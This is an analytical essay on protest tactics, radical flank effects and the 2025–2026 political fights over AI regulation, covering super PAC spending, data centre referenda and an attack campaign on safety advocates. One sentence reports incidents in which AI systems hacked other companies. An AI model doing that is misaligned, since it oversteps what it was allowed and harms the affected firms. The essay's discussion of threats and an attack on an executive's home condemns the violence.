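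A radical group can help moderates by making them look less extreme. Someone who considers a rally extreme may change their mind after seeing vandalism. A radical group can also harm moderates if the public sees the movement as one group and blames the people at the rally for the damage. The effect depends largely on whether people see the groups as separate. Suppose a radical protest raises support for a moderate group by 4 points among people who can tell the two apart, and lowers it by 10 points among people who can't. The moderates then gain support overall only if more than about 71% of the public can tell them apart.

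### What extreme protest costs the people who do it

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. People read about moderate or extreme protests for causes such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The extreme protests were those that people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. They lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

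Sympathisers reacted this way too. Conservatives thought less of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals thought less of protesters who stopped Trump's supporters from reaching a rally. Feinberg says in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) that extreme protest against Trump even made people more willing to support him. According to the researchers, extreme protest loses support because observers judge it immoral, feel less connected to the protesters and stop identifying with them.

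Activists may not expect this. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists thought the tactics would win public support, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

There is less agreement about harm to the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two later studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme climate protests reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no sign of reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Opinions on superintelligence are less settled than opinions on climate change, so a bad impression of the protesters could harm the cause more.

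### What a radical group does for its neighbours

Most of the questions in those experiments were about the group that had protested. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) studied how one group affects support for another in the same movement. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, and the second, on climate change, had 1,656.

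Radical tactics, such as property damage and violence, hurt the group that used them and helped the moderate one:

| What people rated | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group (1–7) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
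| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Neither experiment found any harm to the wider cause. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

Radical aims had much less effect. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The difference in aims did not significantly change support for the moderate group. These results give little support to some advocates' hope that demanding a total ban will make modest rules look reasonable, though the researchers measured support for organisations, not laws.

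The design also favoured contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were connected. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who tried to link the groups could weaken the benefit to moderates or even turn it into harm.

### A blockade outside the laboratory

From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, repeatedly blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, used the blockade to look for a radical flank effect among real groups. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

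Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to an early report by Social Change Lab, which ran the study. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil seemed to make people who already identified with Friends of the Earth more supportive of climate policies and others less supportive, although the lab was unsure how large this effect was.

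A United Nations climate conference began the day before the blockade, so the news that fortnight was full of climate stories. The researchers answer that if those stories explained the result, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have correlated with support for climate policies. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a control group. The survey may also have sharpened the contrast between the two organisations by asking about them together. The lab's funding from the Climate Emergency Fund is another concern, because the fund also finances disruptive climate groups, but the lab registered its analysis in advance.

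### Protest and votes in the 1960s

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied votes instead of opinions about groups. He compared American counties within 100 miles of a black-led protest in the two years before a presidential election with counties that had no such protest nearby. In counties that were at least 90% white, where the totals mostly reflect white voters, nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

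Places where people protest may differ from other places in ways that also affect voting. Wasow therefore used the weather as a natural experiment. In April 1968, after Martin Luther King's assassination, 137 violent protests broke out across the country, and they were less likely where it rained. If rain that week affected November's vote only by preventing protests, comparing wet and dry counties shows how the protests affected the vote. By this method, he estimated that they reduced the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when few protests took place, had no clear relationship with the vote, which supports his assumption.

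Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without those protests, using a smaller estimate of about two points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

News coverage probably explains much of this, since few voters saw a protest in person. In Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, Wasow said that nonviolent protests tended to produce front-page headlines about civil rights, while violent ones produced headlines with words like "riot". Nonviolent protesters could still be very disruptive. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma because they expected the police there to attack peaceful marchers in front of cameras.

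Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these findings directly to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. The findings are even harder to apply to a campaign about AI. Wasow's result on headlines probably applies more widely, because a violent act gives reporters something to write about other than the cause.

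### Why the results differ

Participants in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues rated each group separately, so they could reject one and approve of the other. In the 1968 election, a white moderate who admired peaceful civil rights organisations but feared riots still had to choose between Humphrey and Nixon. Violence alone can't explain the different results, because the radical climate group in the experiment also attacked people's cars and the moderate group still gained support.

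This matters for a coalition that wants laws, because a moderate organisation may become more popular while the party it relies on to pass its bill loses votes.

Politics also affects who sees the groups as separate. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, was related to opinions of Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations. For every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. Neither change lasted. Commenters are unusually engaged, but this pattern should worry a coalition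 that needs both left and right.

Opponents can deliberately link a moderate group to a radical one. In 2023 Britain's energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour also opposed new oil and gas licences. Public support for a ban on new licences fell that summer, mainly among Conservative voters. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) think the government's arguments about energy security, rather than the protests, caused the fall. When they surveyed 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

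The damage to the policy was temporary. By February 2025 more people supported the ban than opposed it, and Labour kept it after taking office. But ministers had also cited Just Stop Oil to justify harsher protest laws, and those laws apply to peaceful organisations too. A radical group's tactics can therefore harm a moderate group even if the public never confuses the two.

### Lawful protest against AI

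The best-known protests against AI have not been extreme by the definition Feinberg and colleagues use. PauseAI bars its members from illegal activity. At the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026, people carried signs and gave speeches outside Anthropic's office. The speakers included Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, and Nate Soares of MIRI. Michaël Trazzi, who organised that protest, had spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025.

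Many people would call these protesters' demands radical, but in the experiments radical aims had little effect on moderate groups when the tactics were peaceful. Leicht's fear that experts will suffer for what protesters do therefore applies more to illegal disruption than to marches.

A lawbreaking group would endanger other AI groups more than Just Stop Oil endangered Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab itself suggests that moderates benefit most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart. Just Stop Oil was a household name, whereas many people have never heard of PauseAI and could easily confuse it with Stop AI, a separate group. Some advocates, such as Soares, also take part in both research and protest.

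Disruption can bring attention, which advocates of slowing AI still want. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular, but it made home insulation a much more prominent issue, according to Social Change Lab research reported by Transformer. More moderate groups then made progress on policy. Coverage of Just Stop Oil tended to rise and fall with coverage of oil and gas licences, except in the busiest months, when it focused on the group itself. AI already gets plenty of coverage, so a blockade would add less, and it could lose advocates some of their support among Republicans.

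### Threats, an attack and the response

In late 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after the authorities and the company's security staff warned of a threat allegedly made by an activist. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. An allegation against one member doesn't show that the group approves of threats, and both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

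After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum over a couple of years, though that doesn't make him a member or representative of the group. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days, police also arrested two people over a separate incident at the house and released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first man, and none of these arrests establishes guilt or motive.

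According to Transformer, AI safety advocates quickly condemned the attack, while many people outside their community joked about it or praised it on social media. These reactions suggest that the people cheering weren't mainly those who had spent years warning about superintelligence, though social media comments can't show how common approval of the attack is.

The Center for AI Safety had already faced a smaller problem of association when it parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, over his talk of burning down AI labs. It had hired him just over two weeks earlier. After clips of his podcast remarks spread, the centre said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who learned their lives were at risk would reasonably want AI shut down.

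Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may benefit more if they openly separate themselves from radicals, but they didn't test this. It could also fail, because people who see a clip of the radicals may never hear that the moderates disowned them. Researchers could test this by showing one group of people a news report about a violent incident, a second group the same report with a condemnation from PauseAI, and a third an unrelated story. All three groups would then rate PauseAI, an expert organisation such as METR, and a law on testing powerful models. If the condemnation improved the ratings, it would be worth issuing one prominently after every incident.

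### Does alarm cause violence, and does organising prevent it?

Some people argue that warnings of extinction encourage violence, because someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may see an attack as the lesser evil. The suspect's reported writings fit this argument but can't prove it. A very large number of people have heard the warnings, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. To show that the warnings raise the risk of violence, researchers would have to compare people who heard them with similar people who didn't, which is hard because attacks are so rare.

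Transformer offers climate change as a counterexample. Activists have called it a threat to human survival for decades without causing the violence against oil executives that this theory would predict. The comparison is imperfect because climate change is gradual and has many causes, whereas warnings about superintelligence often describe a sudden danger from a handful of companies. Messages about corporate power may carry a similar risk. After a health insurance executive was killed in December 2024, many young people online who were angry about corporate power treated the suspect as a folk hero. So AI populists who never mention extinction would still need to be careful about how they describe company leaders.

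Advocates can describe a danger honestly and still explain why violence is both wrong and self-defeating. Besides the moral argument, they can cite research showing that extreme tactics usually reduce support for a movement. A law or treaty to slow AI would need a great deal of support.

The second claim is that organised politics gives angry people a lawful outlet. Transformer makes this argument too, and it is plausible, because a campaign can give frightened people something useful to do, and organisers can set rules and notice when someone starts to talk about violence. But Transformer presents no data, and nobody can count the people who might have turned to violence but joined a campaign instead. The incidents don't settle the matter either. The man arrested in April had reportedly been in contact with a lawful group, though posting messages is very different from campaigning with other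 people. If the allegation about the member of Stop AI is true, even close involvement doesn't always prevent a threat.

Researchers could test both claims for attitudes towards violence, though not for violent acts. They could randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction, the same warning with an invitation to a local campaign meeting, or an unrelated article, and then ask them whether violence against a company is ever justified. If the warning alone raised approval of violence and adding the invitation lowered it again, both claims would gain support. They could ask again a few months later, when some of those invited would have joined a campaign.

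## What the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 show

Lawful campaigns against the AI industry had their first large tests in 2025 and 2026, in Congress, the midterm elections and local votes on data centres. The industry lost nearly all the contests that drew attention, but most of these defeats can be explained with little reference to anyone's tactics.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision so that states that kept regulating AI would lose some federal broadband money. Large technology companies and their investors supported the provision because they didn't want to follow fifty sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

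The moratorium's opponents wanted very different things. Senators such as Warren, a Democrat, and Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to keep state protections for consumers. Seventeen Republican governors objected that Washington was taking power from the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to save laws that protect children, along with a law in her state, Tennessee, against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Bannon wanted to stop the big technology companies from escaping regulation. AI safety advocates hoped states would regulate the most powerful models, as California and New York did later that year. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it, asking for a federal transparency standard instead.

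The groups could work together because a defensive alliance only has to preserve existing law. Suppose 40 senators want rules for dangerous models, 35 want only to protect children, and 25 want only to protect musicians and other workers. If each group prefers the existing state laws to a moratorium, all 100 will vote against the moratorium. But if each also prefers the existing laws to the other groups' bills, no new bill will get more than 40 votes, and most bills need 60 to get past a filibuster in the Senate.

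The Senate's rules also helped. Removing the moratorium from a budget bill took a simple majority, so if all 47 Democrats and their independent allies voted for removal, they needed only four Republicans. Blackburn had briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz, and when she abandoned it the moratorium was doomed. Cruz then voted to remove it too. The 99 votes for removal therefore overstate how many senators cared about state AI laws, since some senators voted against the moratorium only because it was going to fail anyway.

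The 1 July vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI, which matters a good deal to people who want AI slowed, but the allies had not agreed on how any state should use that power. The vote didn't slow any company down, and it didn't bind the president, who targeted state laws that December by executive order, without a Senate vote.

### Three ways to spend money on an election

By November 2026 the allies and their opponents had moved on to elections. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million by Gage's count. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money went to the primaries, where the two largest networks spent $50.7 million, and by late October only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had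 gone to contested general-election races, as Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish that industry's critics and reward its friends in both parties. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

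Leading the Future most wanted to punish Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin note that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the winner held similar views. Summaries of Public First's November results leave out this loss, which came in its most expensive race.

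Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Gage counts three competitive races, and the network's Republican candidate lost each one. The biggest was for the Senate in South Carolina, where the network spent up to $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the network's $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina went to her primary campaign. Her defeat in November is therefore weak evidence of what that money could do in a general election.

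Public First backed candidates in both parties because it wanted both to support binding rules for AI developers. In July its nonprofit arm also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Sledge reports that Anthropic gave that nonprofit $40 million and barred it from spending the money on elections. Other donors, such as Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own, should therefore have funded the network's election advertising. Anthropic's gifts may still have helped indirectly by paying for work that other donations would otherwise have covered.

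Gage lists four Democrats as Public First's general-election candidates, and all four won. They included Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener, who ran for a safe Democratic seat in San Francisco. Of Public First's five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

The populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates instead of promoting them, and every candidate they targeted lost. Guardrails Alliance began with $1.2 million against three candidates Leading the Future had backed: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California. It later added Buckhout and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending and targeted six Republicans, including Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas.

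Sorting these candidates by party explains most of the results:

| What the committees did | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First supported them | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future supported them, outside safe seats | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together attacked them | 0 of 1 won | 0 of 9 won |

Flint and Buckhout appear twice because the industry supported them and the populists attacked them. If each person is counted once, one of 15 Republicans and five of six Democrats won. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the industry's Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by the safety network's Public First.

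Public First's poor record with Republicans is therefore weak evidence that working with both parties fails. Without its help, the Republicans it backed might have lost by more, or by less if voters disliked outside money. Besides winning seats, Public First wanted some Republicans in Congress to support AI rules, and the votes of Ricketts and others in 2027 will be a better measure of that than election results.

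### Why eleven defeats prove little

"Eleven for eleven" sounds like overwhelming proof that attacking the industry's friends works. But both populist committees attacked Husted, so the eleven targets were ten people. Many of them were also likely to lose anyway. If each had the same chance of losing, and the races had nothing to do with one another, the chance of a clean sweep would be:

| Chance that each target loses | All 11 lose | All 10 lose |
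|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 11% |
| 90% | 31% | 35% |

So even if the advertisements had no effect, a clean sweep would have been unsurprising at the higher figure and not very rare at the lower one.

Results in the same election are correlated, because a national swing affects a party's candidates everywhere. Suppose that Democrats were equally likely to have a very good year or an ordinary one, and that each of the nine Republican targets had a 95% chance of losing in a very good year and a 65% chance in an ordinary one. Each target's overall chance of losing would be 80%. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time, but with the shared swing they would all lose about 33% of the time.

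Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. In the example, the chance that all nine targets lose rises to 63% once we know that Democrats had a very good year.

A committee can raise its success rate further by attacking candidates who are already likely to lose. Buckhout was challenging a sitting Democrat in a terrible year for Republicans. White has described cryptocurrency committees doing the opposite, giving small sums to near-certain winners. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), she calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Populists have as much reason to target likely losers as the industry has to back likely winners. Neither practice is dishonest, since donors want their money to count,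 but the win rate then mostly measures how well the committee reads forecasts.

Populists can fairly point to Gomez as the exception, because a swing towards Democrats doesn't explain why a sitting Democrat lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. He might have lost because of the AI money, or because voters in a left-wing district wanted someone further left, and one race isn't enough to tell which.

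Flint's, Feely's and Gomez's races were still too close to call on the morning after the election. Advertising could have mattered in races that close, because persuading one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by a percentage point. A fairer test of the attacks would compare the targeted Republicans with others who had similar districts and forecasts. If the untargeted ones did 8 points worse than in the previous election and the targeted ones did 10 points worse, the extra 2 points would be some evidence that the attacks worked, whether or not anyone lost a seat because of them.

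### Did AI money become a liability?

Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". Some of the best evidence for its strategy comes from what donors did before the election. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future at the end of September, after a backlash among OpenAI's staff. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving. Leading the Future's main committee reported no new donations for the third quarter. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

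Curi says Guardrails Alliance helped rally tech workers against the industry's committees, so it may deserve part of the credit for Brockman's retreat. But that autumn AI companies also faced alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and over incidents in which their systems had hacked other companies. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's main mistake was to bet against voters who wanted regulation. Its donors could have withdrawn because they were losing, even if nobody had attacked them.

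The network's own choices had also changed. It gave $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which seems at odds with discouraging regulation. The industry may have been trying to buy goodwill from its critics, or the network may have backed Moran because he was a safe winner.

Some Democrats won while taking a hard line on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who called in October for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself, won a Senate seat in Michigan. Sherrod Brown, who made data centres a central issue, beat Husted in Ohio even though cryptocurrency companies had spent more than $64 million to help Husted. These victories show that a candidate can take such positions and win a competitive state in a good year for the party, but not that the positions helped. The effect of party is also hard to separate from the pro-AI side's results.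 Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage and The American Conservative classify differently, spent about $2 million supporting four Republican Senate candidates, and all four lost.

### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin will now require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

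Several of the measures were only advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said the city council should not approve data centres, but the council may still do so. The 41 places were also not a random sample of the country. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that residents began more than half of the measures, and people rarely collect signatures for such a measure where nobody objects to data centres. Still, 77% of the votes went against data centres, far more than either party could win in most of these places. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of people across Ohio wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, so the opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted.

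The populists' hopes depend on what these voters objected to. Trapnell lists water, electricity, noise, large plots of land and pressure on the local grid. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. In their account, the dispute is part of a long struggle over who has to live beside industry. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) does mention the rapid expansion of AI, but alongside electricity costs and local control.

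In Illinois, mentioning AI in referendum questions about data centres made no obvious difference to the results. The question in Joliet reportedly described the buildings as powering artificial intelligence. Four townships in Madison County were asked only about data centre development, and *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that between 74% and 83% of their voters opposed it. The comparison is weak evidence, because the places differ in other ways and most people already know what data centres are for. But it fits the view that residents would have voted against the buildings whatever ran inside them.

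Researchers could test this more directly with a survey that describes a data centre that generates its own power, recycles its water and makes no noise. They could tell half the respondents that it will train advanced AI and the other half that it will store medical records. If most opponents dropped their objections in both cases, bills and land would explain the vote. If opposition stayed high only for AI, campaigners would have reason to think these voters might support limits on training too.

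In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a remarkable share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but the question combines two subjects that AI safety advocates need to tell apart. A retired couple worried about their electricity bill, a programmer worried about extinction and a builder who wants the data centre for the work would all give the same answer. Voters can also call several issues "major". The poll shows that AI mattered to voters to some extent, but not how much it mattered compared with prices or health care, or what those voters wanted done.

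### The campaign against safety advocates

The industry and its allies were also fighting for public opinion. Social scientists call organised opposition to a movement counter-mobilisation, and much of it appeared at once in September 2026. On 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation in posts that drew more than 170 million views. AI researchers had quit over safety before, but attracted little notice. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that this resignation spread because a year of alarming AI news had made people outside the industry uneasy. Amodei then published an essay calling for developers to pace their work, and other company leaders agreed.

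Top administration figures responded within days, and by 15 September they were attacking effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The following week, a memo circulating in the White House called effective altruism the source of an "AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among those who built the movement, though he has said he isn't a member. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote the memo.

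Government officials posted under their own names, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy. It is harder to tell who was behind the other accounts. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or claiming that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each line of attack became much more common after Coxon resigned. The busiest accounts included those of Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to Sacks.

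This shows that people with a stake in the industry amplified the attacks, but not that they coordinated them. Independent critics would also have posted more after such a big story. Johnston found some with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think fear of AI is hype. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, made a similar case under his own name in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He accepts that Coxon's fears are sincere but argues that Coxon held them long before joining the AI companies, and that an organised network helped to publicise his exit. Johnston also chose the search terms and writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, an AI advocacy group.

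The evidence of payment is better for an earlier set of posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) followed the links that influencers shared on X. Many of these links passed through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign before the reader reached the article. A marketing company called Urban Legend appears to use that address to pay influencers for clicks. From these links, the investigation identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers, over more than a year. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", many called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke", and only three took a cautious view of AI.

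A tracking link can show that a post is part of a paid campaign without identifying the client. One post, however, was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future's main donors. The evidence against Innovation Council Action is more circumstantial and consists partly of influencers promoting articles by one of the group's advisers. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reports that two of the group's three directors are executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded. The firm says it is not a donor and is not involved, and that its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity. The group had pledged $100 million for the midterms, but Hashim found no record of it spending any of that money on them.

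The attacks didn't calm the public. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seemed to grow during them. But Coxon's warning was still spreading at the time, so worry might have grown even faster without the attacks. Hostility could also have fallen among Republicans while rising nationally.

### Which side moved first?

The industry's groups began organizing before the groups that oppose them, which gives little support to the frequent warning from advocates that a populist fight would provoke the industry. Leading the Future began in August 2025, some ten months before Guardrails Alliance and more than a year before Tomorrow Together announced its spending. Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026, and some of the paid posts are older than that. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to counter its industry money, and Guardrails Alliance later did the same.

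Populism in a looser sense did come first. Bannon and many local opponents of data centres were active before Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, only a month after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Its donors may have decided after that defeat that they needed more allies in Congress. But they had enough reason to organise even without any protests, because Fairshake's success in 2024 had already given them a model and the states were passing laws they disliked.

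The September campaign followed one researcher's resignation and a chief executive's essay, and was clearly not a response to populist tactics. Its targets included the people least like populists. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, which tests models with the companies' consent, and compared AI safety experts to the people who moderated social media, whom it calls a "censorship industry". Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism" even though he runs an AI company. Advocates can't expect expertise or good relations with developers to protect them once they ask for something the industry and the White House don't want.

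Populist tactics could still make the opposition worse. Leading the Future ended the year with just over $20 million and says it is committed to "a multi-cycle effort". Hashim and Irwin expected its remaining donors to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. If those donors fund only Republicans, after a year in which populists attacked nine Republicans and one Democrat, the warning about provocation would look stronger. But they might do so only because Democrats now control Congress and are writing the strictest AI bills.
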